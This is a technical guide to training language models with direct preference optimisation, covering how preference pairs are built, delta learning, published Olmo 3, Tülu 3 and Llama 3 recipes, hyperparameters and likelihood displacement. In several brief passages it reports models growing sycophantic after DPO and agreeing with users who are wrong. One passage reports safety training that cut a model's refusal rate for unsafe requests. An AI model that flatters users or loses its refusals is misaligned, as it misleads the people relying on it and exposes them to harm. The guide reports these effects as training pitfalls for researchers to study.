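Pairing the best answer with the worst teaches the model whatever separates a very good answer from a bad one. The label is unlikely to be wrong, but if the answers score 9, 7 and 3, the model learns nothing about why the 9 is better than the 7. If the 3 has a crude fault that the model rarely commits, the pair may teach it little.

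Pairing the best answer with a random other answer produces some pairs that teach large differences in quality and others that teach small ones. A third of the time, it also trains the model away from the answer that scored 7, which is a decent answer.

Adjacent pairing has the same first training step as best with worst. The responses scored 7 and 6 are each preferred in one pair and rejected in another, and every pair has equal weight at the start, so the two pushes on each response cancel. The methods diverge later. For the modelled probability to reach 0.9, a pair's margin must reach 2.2. Best with worst requires one such margin, between the 9 and the 3, while adjacent pairing requires three, for a total separation of 6.6. With adjacent pairing, the model therefore has to learn the whole ranking and move further from the reference model. It also has to separate the 7 from the 6 as firmly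 as the 6 from the 3, although the judge is most likely to be wrong about a one-point difference.

The Tülu team paired the best answer with a random lower-scoring one. This no longer worked well by the time of Olmo 3. When the Olmo team updated the method with a newer judge and better models to write the answers, the average score was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from its previous dataset, probably because all the answers had become good and the pairs contained little contrast. Ensuring that weak models wrote some of the answers raised the score to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer raised it to 57.4.

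There may be a limit to how bad the rejected answer should be. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends pairing the best available answer with a rejected one that scores about two standard deviations below the prompt's average. In the example, the average is 6.25 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so the target is about 1.9 and the answer scoring 3 comes closest. The rule makes a difference when a team samples dozens of answers and the worst scores far below the rest. As a shortcut, the paper rejects the lowest-scoring of five random samples, though for normally distributed scores that answer averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

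A team can also create the rejected answer deliberately. To teach precise instruction following, the Tülu team took prompts with several constraints and used GPT-4o to rewrite each prompt with one constraint relaxed. An answer to the rewritten prompt breaks the original constraint, so it can serve as the rejected answer. Training on about 20,000 such pairs clearly improved the score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, with little loss in other skills.

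### Filtering and removing test questions

The Olmo team removed pairs whose chosen answer named another developer's model and pairs on irrelevant topics, such as requests to generate images. It did not filter the rejected answers because a faulty one may provide a useful contrast.

The team also kept only those chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens, to stop the model learning that longer answers are better. The resulting model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on some mathematics benchmarks, but the developers almost always preferred it in manual tests. It was also better after the reinforcement learning that followed. The team suspects this was because shorter answers made better use of that stage's length limit.

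Stricter filtering doesn't always help. The Tülu team generated more than 66,000 additional instruction-following pairs and used programs to check whether the chosen answers met their constraints. Only about 26,000 passed. Adding those pairs raised the IFEval score by one point but slightly lowered the average, so the team used the unchecked version of the data.

The last step is to remove training examples that overlap with test questions, because a model may score well on a test by having seen its questions before. Olmo 3's developers split every test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and removed a training example if it contained at least half of a question's runs. A question of 27 tokens has 20 such runs, so ten matches were enough. The team made exceptions for stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which match by accident. Public datasets need the same check.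 The Tülu team used a version of UltraFeedback from which questions from TruthfulQA, one of the team's benchmarks, had been removed.

### Delta learning

If a model learns from the contrast between two answers, neither answer may have to be very good. Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning from pairs whose chosen answers are no better than its own, as long as the rejected answers are even worse. SFT on those chosen answers would either fail to improve the model or make it worse.

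In their simplest experiment, the team counted the bold section headings in each answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average before they trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. Two other experiments, including an earlier pilot with weak models' answers, used answer quality instead of headings.

| Pairs | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO | DPO with labels reversed |
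|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three headings over two (headings per answer) | 5.9 | 4.4 | 81.1 | 1.1 |
| Weak models' answers over weaker ones, Llama 3.2 3B (benchmark average) | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | – |
| Weak models' answers over weaker ones, Llama 3.1 8B (benchmark average) | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B's own answers over a 3B model's (benchmark average) | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

SFT moved the model towards the chosen answers, while DPO moved it in the direction from the rejected answers to the chosen ones, and well past the chosen ones. In the headings experiment, DPO left the heading count at 6.1 when both answers had three headings, so the effect came from the difference between the answers. When the answers differed in headings, the trained model turned almost every word into a heading, which no one would want. DPO has no way to separate the differences a team wants exaggerated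 from the others.

The gains in quality were much smaller, at 0.4 to 1.2 points. In the full-scale test, the team took Tülu 3's 8B SFT model and its prompts, and replaced the original preference pairs with answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, against 63.0 with the original pairs. The 3B model itself scored only 57.5. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computing, and no judge was needed to label them. Having GPT-4o relabel the pairs gave 62.9, which did not improve the average.

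The same team then built 21 datasets, one from every pair of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o score samples of the answers from 1 to 5 to measure the quality gap within pairs. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers stopped mattering once it matched that of the model in training. The two datasets that made the model worse paired chosen answers from the 72B model with rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. During those runs, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good answers, because even the rejected ones were better than its own. This is indirect evidence against adjacent pairing when all the answers are strong.

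### Why weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, which sorts points into two classes using a vector of weights. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the ideal one. If a student is right 80% of the time and its two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, the cosines of their angles with the ideal vector are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31 respectively.

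Training makes the better teacher's label more likely and the worse teacher's label less likely. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Where they disagree, the better teacher is right more often, so the average update has a component of 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 in the ideal direction. This component is positive whenever one teacher is more accurate than the other, even if both are poor.

The teachers' mistakes also move the student. Training helps at first if

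(c − r)(1 − s²) > s × o

where c, r and s are the cosines for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The overlap o measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.28 × 0.35 ≈ 0.096, so o has to stay below about 0.12. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular and o is usually close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

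The proof assumes those errors are unrelated, but two language models from the same family share tendencies, and the student may have been trained on text from similar models.

### Olmo 3's preference data

Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. For Think, the developers used Qwen3-32B's answers to 200,000 prompts as the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B's answers as the rejected ones, with the reasoning included in both. They did this partly because few open models showed their reasoning, so a judge would have had little variety to compare.

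The team first tried SFT on the Qwen3-32B answers alone. A 7B development model's average score over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, although Qwen3-32B itself scored 83.2. The team thinks these answers were weaker than the examples the model had already imitated. DPO with the same answers, paired with those from the 0.6B model, raised the average to 72.9. Seven of the ten benchmarks improved, but instruction following fell by 4.5 points.

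The released 32B models show where DPO helped most. Both columns for each version come from the same training sequence, before reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 8.2 | 23.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 42.2 | 69.7 |
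| IFEval (instruction following) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 92.1 | 88.9 |

These are offline scores for released models, and they don't measure some side effects. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that sycophantic agreement rose after the 7B model's DPO stage.

For Instruct, the team used about 260,000 prompts and three kinds of pairs. The first were delta pairs from the same two Qwen models, this time without their reasoning. The second were judged pairs, made with the improved method that always rejects the lowest-scoring response. The third came from 10,000 multi-turn conversations in which the two versions differ only in the last answer, so the label clearly refers to that answer. For half of these conversations, a language model extended a single prompt with follow-up requests. The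 other half used related questions or paraphrases as the earlier turns.

On nine benchmarks, a development model averaged 57.6 with delta pairs alone, 57.4 with judged pairs alone and 60.4 with both. The team describes the two as complementary, but the evidence comes mostly from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 with delta pairs to 66.9 with both. That rise accounts for more than two thirds of the average gain over delta pairs. Instruction following and chat account for most of the rest, and three of the nine scores fell slightly.

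### The limits of a single pair of models

Curci and colleagues tested delta learning on more models and got much worse results. They started from a dataset for OLMo 2's 1B model, in which a judge had ranked answers written by many models. They kept the prompts and replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model. The table shows the change in average score over seven benchmarks. The column for five model pairs is an average over separate runs, and one of the pairs is Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the combination used for Olmo 3.

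| Model trained | Many writers, with judge | Qwen3-4B over 0.6B | Five model pairs, average | Nine writers, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | – | – |

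The judged data performed best in almost every case. The exceptions were on Mistral 7B, where two model pairs matched or slightly beat it, but no dataset helped much.

Their explanation is that fixed writers leave fingerprints. Suppose that a larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and a smaller one in 30%. Someone who saw only the bullet points could guess which answer was labelled as chosen with an accuracy of

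½ + ½ × |0.9 − 0.3| = 0.8

If one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, DPO can reduce its loss by learning the stylistic differences between the two models and ignoring quality. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because those differences persist throughout the dataset. If many models write the responses and a judge chooses between them, a model that often uses bullet points will sometimes write the rejected response, so bullet points become a less reliable predictor of which response is preferred.

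Length and formatting often revealed which answer was chosen. The chosen answer was longer in 81% of the pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% in the judged data. Answers from the OLMo 2 models differed little in length but differed in formatting. On a set of mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only features such as bold type and answer markers ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one 83% of the time, and 100% of the time for another model pair. Models trained on data from a single model pair learned to tell chosen from rejected answers much more reliably than those trained on the judged data, but their benchmark scores improved less.

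This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the team did not remove the clues and retrain. The team did test one prediction by drawing answers from nine models, ranked in three tiers by benchmark scores, without using a judge. The results in the last column are better than the average for single model pairs in three of four cases, but most are still far below the results from the judged data.

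These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier successes. Most of the models here were finished chat assistants with little left to gain, which may explain part of the difference. But Curci and colleagues also trained OLMo 2's 1B SFT model, which gained 4.8 points from the judged data and lost 0.1 on average with single-model pairs. Geng and colleagues had raised the 7B SFT model of the same family by 5.0 points using pairs from two small Qwen models. The studies differ in the size of the model trained, the models that wrote the answers and the benchmarks, and no experiment has yet separated these factors.

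Delta pairs are still a sensible first dataset because they cost little. Before training on them, a team can run the same kind of check as Curci and colleagues to see how well length and formatting alone predict the label. If these features predict it well, adding writers or judged pairs is probably worth the expense.

### Random selection is hard to beat

When labels are expensive, active selection tries to use them on the most informative prompts. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an active method with choosing pairs at random in online DPO, using the same number of labels for each. The active method kept the prompts on which the model was least certain, then chose the pairs of answers whose implicit rewards differed most.

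In tests on four models with up to seven billion parameters, active selection did not consistently improve the win rate over the SFT model. With Qwen3 1.7B and a strong reward model as the judge, active and random selection did not differ significantly. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, random selection did better. Each round of selection and training also took about 20 times as long with the active method. The team argues that fresh answers from the current model are already varied and relevant, so a random sample is informative enough.

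The one clear benefit of active selection was that Gemma 2B's accuracy on general benchmarks barely changed. With random selection, some runs collapsed, and accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. Stronger models rarely had this problem, and a better judge may be a cheaper way to prevent it. With the weakest judge in the study, models could win more than 90% of comparisons while losing more than ten points of general accuracy.

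Oh and colleagues tried only one selection method, and others may work better. Their result is compatible with Olmo 3's hand-built mixes, because choosing how much of the data covers each subject is separate from choosing individual prompts. A team can set the proportions by experiment and then sample prompts at random within each subject.

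## Setting up and watching the training run

Once the pairs are ready, the DPO run is short. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 pairs in four to six hours on a single server. Most of the effort goes into finding good settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of β and learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the model's parameters). They estimate from an LLM judge's ratings of the 4B models that DPO with good settings beats the SFT model in 73% of comparisons, and that the best settings beat the worst in 85%. The worst settings left the model worse than it was before DPO.

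### Published settings

Published recipes mostly follow one of two patterns. Ordinary DPO sums the log-ratios of an answer's tokens, often with a β of about 0.1. *OLMo* (2024), on the first Olmo model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on Llama 3, both give that value. Length-normalised DPO averages them instead, usually with a β of 5. Tülu 3, Olmo 3, *SmolTulu* (2024), which adapts the Tülu recipe to a small model, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), on a later 7B model, all use this version. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) gives settings for low-rank training, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

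| Run | Loss | β | Learning rate | Pairs per step | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Ordinary | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | – | 3 |
| Llama 3 | Ordinary, with additions | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | – | – |
| Tülu 3 8B | Length-normalised | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Length-normalised | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 1 |
| Delta learning sweeps | Length-normalised | 5 or 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 1 |
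| Olmo 3 7B Think | Length-normalised | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 128 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Length-normalised | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 128 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Length-normalised | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 1 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B Instruct | Length-normalised | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 1 |
| Low-rank training | Ordinary | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 1 |

No row is a safe default for another model or dataset. Mahadik and colleagues tried nine settings on Olmo 3's Instruct pairs, then the same nine on UltraFeedback. The same setting was best on both datasets for the 0.6B model, but for the 8B and 14B models, the best setting on the Olmo 3 pairs was the worst on UltraFeedback.

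### The starting checkpoint

DPO starts from the SFT model, so it helps to get SFT right first. *Olmo 3* reports that starting the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint raised its average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, before any preference training. The resulting model still gave short answers with no leftover reasoning.

Too much SFT can leave a model's samples too similar to form preference pairs. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports stopping SFT after two epochs, or passes through the data, because with more training the model kept reproducing the original correct answer.

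The text in the pairs should also follow the model's expected format. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) formatted its OLMo 2 pairs with the model's official chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, and dropped any pair in which either text exceeded 2,048 tokens. In another experiment, it truncated long texts at the end instead. Truncation keeps more pairs, but a truncated answer has no ending, so the model can't learn from it when to stop.

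### Choosing β

β affects training in two ways. It multiplies the whole gradient, and it determines how soon a pair loses its pull as the two log-ratios move apart. The usual optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels the multiplication because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. What remains is mostly the second effect. With β at 0.1, a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once its log-ratios differ by 22. With β at 0.01 and the same difference, the weight is still 0.45, so the pair goes on pushing the model away from the reference.

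A low β can still work well. On the Olmo 3 Instruct data, Mahadik and colleagues got their best overall averages with β at 0.01 for every model size. That was the lowest value they tried, so the best value may be even lower.

By contrast, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that a 70B Llama model trained towards "self-expression" values with β at 0.05 collapsed into counting upwards or repeating itself at the end of its answers. The team raised β to 0.2 for that run. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the rate for Tülu 3's 70B model, so a lower rate might also have fixed the problem. β and the learning rate both limit how far the model moves, so a team should tune them together. OpenAI's code example for its hosted service sets β to 0.1.

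### Length-normalised DPO

An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so long answers tend to have larger log-ratios than short ones. Ordinary DPO can therefore easily lower its loss without learning anything about quality. Suppose the chosen answer has 1,000 tokens and the rejected one has 200, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The log-ratios are then 10 and 2. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, solely because the chosen answer is longer.

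Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of its answer before comparing them:

margin = β × [log-ratio(chosen) / length(chosen) − log-ratio(rejected) / length(rejected)]

In the example both averages are 0.01, the margin is zero and the loss stays at 0.69.

The division also changes the meaning of β. For a 500-token answer, a β of 5 multiplies the summed log-ratio by 5/500, or 0.01, which is a tenth of the strength of an ordinary β of 0.1. The two settings match only for 50-token answers. For a reasoning model's 10,000-token answer, a β of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.0005. A team that switches from one loss to the other and keeps its old β will therefore get a very different run.

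This conversion makes the published recipes look more alike. For a 500-token answer, the Olmo team's β of 5 is equivalent to the β of 0.01 that worked best for Mahadik and colleagues, and both teams used the same preference data. A β this low restrains the model only weakly. For a pair of 500-token answers to reach a modelled probability of 0.9, their summed log-ratios would have to differ by 220. The low learning rate and single epoch probably do more than β to keep these models near the reference.

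*Tulu 3* compared ordinary DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO, a related method that drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over length and requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. Length-normalised DPO did best overall, and Geng and colleagues adopted it because of that result.

Correcting for length can go too far. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling language models, describes adding a separate regularisation term to try to make DPO less sensitive to length. The team warns that this may weaken the training signal from difficult prompts that need long answers. Length-normalised DPO carries some of the same risk, since each token in a long answer has less weight in the loss. It also doesn't remove a bias towards longer answers in the labels, so chat models may still learn to write them.

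### Why the learning rate is so low

The Olmo 3 developers trained their 7B Think model with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT and 8 × 10⁻⁸ in DPO, which is 625 times lower. For the 7B Instruct model, the DPO rate was 80 times lower than the SFT rate. It was ten times lower in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* and only four times lower for the first OLMo.

Two features of the loss probably explain this. A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. SFT only raises probabilities, so this gradient shrinks as training proceeds and is 0.01 once a token reaches 0.99. DPO also lowers the probabilities of tokens in the rejected answer, and for those the gradient grows, from 0.5 at a probability of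 0.5 to 0.99 at a probability of 0.01. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so only the pair's weight slows the fall, and with a small β that happens late.

A DPO gradient is also a difference between two gradients, one for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer. When the answers are similar, the two gradients largely cancel, leaving a small, noisy remainder. AdamW then scales up this remainder, including the noise, to a step of normal size. A low learning rate keeps such steps from damaging a model that already works.

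Llama 3 is the exception, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for both SFT and DPO. Meta also added a term to the DPO loss that keeps the probability of the chosen answer from falling, which may be why such a high rate worked.

A learning rate can also be too low. For Tülu 3's 70B model, the best rate was 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 5 × 10⁻⁷ depending on the data, and a lower rate did worse. Larger models tend to need lower rates, but not consistently. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the estimated best rate for chat rose from the 0.6B model to the 1.7B model, then fell as model size increased to 14B. The best rate also depended on the goal: for the 4B model, it was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for benchmarks with fixed answers, such as school mathematics and science questions.

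### Epochs and batch size

The first OLMo trained for three epochs, or passes through its preference pairs, but one epoch has since become standard. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* saved a checkpoint after each epoch and generally found that the first had the lowest validation loss (the loss on pairs kept out of training).

Even one epoch can be too much, so the Olmo developers tuned the number of pairs together with the learning rate. Geng and colleagues tried set sizes from 100,000 pairs to their full set of about 265,000, and a subset usually did slightly better than the full set. A team short of time can get much the same information by saving checkpoints during one long run, though the learning rate will not yet have decayed at the early checkpoints.

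A batch of 128 pairs is common for models from 7B upwards. With that batch size, Olmo 3 Instruct's 260,000 pairs make only about 2,000 steps. SmolTulu's developers suspected that small models need larger updates per example, especially to learn reasoning. They used batches of 12 pairs and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷, so their ratio of learning rate to batch size was about 17 times that of Tülu 3 8B. A second version used batches of 32 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

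Results also depend on the random seed. Geng and colleagues trained with their best setting using five seeds and reported the best run, as the Tülu team had done. This is reasonable when the aim is to release one good model, but it makes the reported score higher than a team should expect from a single run.

### Full or low-rank training

Full training updates every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters, trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, and adds their product to that weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 16 adjusts about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

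Training only the added matrices saves most of the memory that the optimiser would otherwise need. Switching them off restores the starting model exactly, so in DPO one copy of the model can act as both the model in training and the reference.

LoRA needs a much higher learning rate. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* tried rates between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ and settled on 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate for Olmo 3 Instruct. The team applied rank-16 matrices to all the attention projections, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. Training took up to 47 hours for a 14B model, so low memory use doesn't guarantee a fast run.

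### Storing the reference probabilities

SmolTulu's developers saved memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities before training. Each pair needs two stored numbers, one per answer, so 260,000 pairs take up about two megabytes.

The stored reference log-probabilities are valid only for the exact model and text that produced them. Changing the chat template, the length limit or the starting checkpoint makes them wrong, but the run will continue without an error message. If the loss doesn't start at 0.69, the stored values don't match the model. Online DPO can't compute these values in advance because its answers are generated during training.

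### Comparing runs before they finish

Validation loss is a poor guide for choosing between runs. Mahadik and colleagues picked the run with the lowest validation loss at each model size and compared it with the other runs on 11 benchmarks. On average it fell about halfway between the worst and best runs, and for the 0.6B model it was the worst run for chat.

Part of the problem is that β changes the scale of the loss. If the log-ratios differ by 10, the loss is 0.31 with β at 0.1 and 0.64 with β at 0.01, although the model has moved equally far. But even among runs with the same β, the rank correlation between lower loss and better scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

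The settings ranked in similar orders on the study's four chat benchmarks, which use LLM judges, but often in different orders on the seven benchmarks with fixed answers. Mahadik and colleagues recommend choosing a chat model by several chat benchmarks and then checking the other benchmarks for losses. Two judges gave closely matching rankings for models of 1.7B and above but different ones at 0.6B, so a very small model is a bad stand-in for a larger one. The Olmo team also tried each candidate by hand, since a benchmark average can miss an irritating habit.

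A team comparing settings doesn't need to finish every run. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings already resembled the final one, with correlations ranging from 0.63 for the 14B model to 0.90 for the 1.7B. For the 4B model, the setting that led at that point also finished first, while the setting that was best for the 1.7B model finished last. A team with nine candidates could train each for 30% of the run and finish only the best two. Excluding evaluation, that would take about as much compute as four full runs instead of nine.

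In simulations based on the study's results, search methods that use earlier results to decide what to try next beat random search only with a large computing budget. With enough computing for about two full runs, no method was detectably better than random search. These results come from a research experiment with one random seed per setting, mostly on one family of models, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

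### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss falls as the gap between two log-ratios grows, and that gap can grow in several ways. All three outcomes below have the same loss when β is 0.1.

| Outcome | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +5 | −5 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Both rise | +15 | +5 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Both fall | −5 | −15 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

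The last row shows likelihood displacement. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31 even though the chosen answer is now about 150 times less likely than under the reference model, because the rejected answer is about 3.3 million times less likely. Probabilities must add up to one, so other answers have become more likely. The pair contains no information about whether those answers are any good.

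Pal and colleagues showed in *Smaug* (2024) that the ordinary DPO loss allows this and that it happens on common datasets, especially when the two answers differ by only a few words. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem may be identical except for one digit. Training then raises the probability of the words after that digit in one solution and lowers the probability of the same words in the other, where the context is almost identical. The two updates interfere, and the gradients above suggest that the downward one doesn't fade by itself.

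Their remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen answer falls below its reference probability. In the last row of the table, the shortfall is 5. If the penalty is twice the shortfall, the margin becomes 0.1 × (10 − 2 × 5) = 0 and the loss returns to 0.69. The loss in the first two rows stays at 0.31.

Razin and colleagues named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and studied which answers gain the probability that the preferred answer loses. In one example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In another, training meant to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74% to 33%. They traced the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Scoring pairs by this similarity and removing the most similar ones largely prevented the harm.

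Displacement has causes besides similar wording. When Geng and colleagues used pairs whose rejected answers were better than the model's own, the probabilities of both answers fell and the model got worse. Lambert mentions two later remedies: Cal-DPO, which adjusts the optimisation, and AlphaPO, which changes the shape of the reward. He adds that the practical effect of displacement is still poorly understood, but that displacement may help explain why online methods can do better than plain DPO.

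The chosen answer's probability can fall without anything being wrong. Over 500 tokens, a log-ratio of −5 means that each token is on average only 1% less likely, and the probability may have moved to equally good paraphrases. For a one-word answer with a starting probability of 0.9, the same log-ratio means a drop to 0.006. It therefore makes sense to track the log-ratio per token and read the model's current outputs. Training software often logs the implicit reward instead, and dividing it by β gives the log-ratio.

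### Llama 3's recipe

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the best-documented large-scale use of DPO. The evidence is a released model with offline scores. Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO required less compute for its large models and performed better, particularly on instruction following.

Training went through six rounds. In each round, annotators held multi-turn conversations with the models and compared answers from two different models at each turn. They rated the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and could then edit it to improve it. Meta kept only pairs from the top two levels because it considered the answers in the other pairs too similar. About 82% of the comparisons were general English conversation, 7% were programming, and the rest covered other languages, reasoning and tool use.

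Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and used it to choose SFT examples. The latest model generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta kept the one the reward model scored highest. After SFT, Meta ran DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons. It then repeated the process, giving annotators harder prompts as the models improved.

The repeated rounds were meant to correct the mismatch between stored answers and the current model. Answers from the best recent models are closer to what the model in training would write, though not strictly its own.

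One of Meta's two changes to the loss was to leave out the formatting tokens, such as the markers that open and close an answer. With these tokens included, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta attributes this to the markers appearing in both the chosen and the rejected answer, which means DPO trains the model to make the same token both more and less likely. A model that has learned a distorted probability for the closing marker will stop too late or too early.

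The other change was an added likelihood term:

loss = DPO loss + 0.2 × negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer

Adding a negative log-likelihood term for the chosen answers amounts to doing a little SFT during DPO, because SFT uses the same loss. The term was meant to preserve the format of the answers and to stop the chosen answer's log-probability from falling. With it, the three outcomes in the earlier table no longer have equal losses, and the outcome in which both probabilities fall has the highest loss.

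Meta also averaged the parameters of models trained on different versions of the data or with different settings, at the reward model, SFT and DPO stages. It doesn't say what problem this was meant to fix. Averaging probably makes the result depend less on any single choice of settings, which would be useful given how much those choices matter.

The description gives no separate measurements for these changes, so it's unclear how much each one helped. The Ling team also added a likelihood term, but it reduced formatting errors differently, by running an extra DPO phase on pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends Meta's masking from formatting markers to common tokens.

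### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The causes below are the most likely, and several can be present at once. It is usually best to change one thing at a time, starting with the learning rate, because changing it requires no new data.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss doesn't start at 0.69 | Stored reference probabilities come from a different checkpoint, template or length limit | Compute them again |
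| Answers don't end, or repeat at the end | Closing markers in the loss, training answers cut off before their end, or too much movement from the reference | Mask the markers, drop overlong pairs, then lower the learning rate or raise β |
| Answers stop in mid-thought | Closing markers in the loss | Mask the markers |
| Output collapses into counting or nonsense | β too low or learning rate too high | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then lower the rate or raise β |
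| Chosen probability falls steeply per token | Nearly identical answers, or rejected answers better than the model's own | Remove those pairs, add a likelihood term, or collect fresh answers |
| Margins grow while test scores drop | Too much training, or pairs that style alone can tell apart | Use an earlier checkpoint or fewer pairs, and test whether length and formatting predict the label |
| Margins and answers barely change | Learning rate too low, or full-training rate used with LoRA | Raise the rate |
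| Reasoning is sound but the format is wrong | Pairs seldom isolate formatting | Add pairs that differ only in format |
| Validation loss improves but chat quality doesn't | The loss is a poor measure of quality | Choose checkpoints by several chat benchmarks and by reading answers |

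## Tuning chat assistants

Chat was the first popular use of DPO, and released assistants still gain from it on offline tests. There is much less evidence from live products. Meta used DPO for small fixes to its social chat characters but has not published a separate measurement of its effect. In a live test by the developer of a mental-health chatbot, DPO made one model worse and did not significantly change two others. Preference pairs can also teach an assistant habits that nobody meant to reward, such as writing long answers or agreeing with users who are wrong.

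### The problems teams try to fix

The broadest goal is helpfulness, which accounts for most of the preference pairs behind general assistants such as Llama 3. Tone is a narrower goal, and OpenAI recommended DPO to its customers for it. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) describes building pairs for tone by using a doctor's original reply as the rejected answer and a more soothing version as the chosen one. This works as intended only if the soothing version keeps the medical content. If the soothing versions tend to leave out warnings, the model will learn to leave them out too.

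A character's persona is harder to capture in a preference pair, because the model has to maintain it throughout a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the models behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chat with a character, mildly test whether it stays within its description, and compare two answers at each turn. They tag answers that break the description, and if both do, they write a better one. An LLM judge found violations in 26.6% of answers from the second version of the model and 5.8% of those from the eighth. Several kinds of training contributed to that fall, so it doesn't measure DPO's effect alone.

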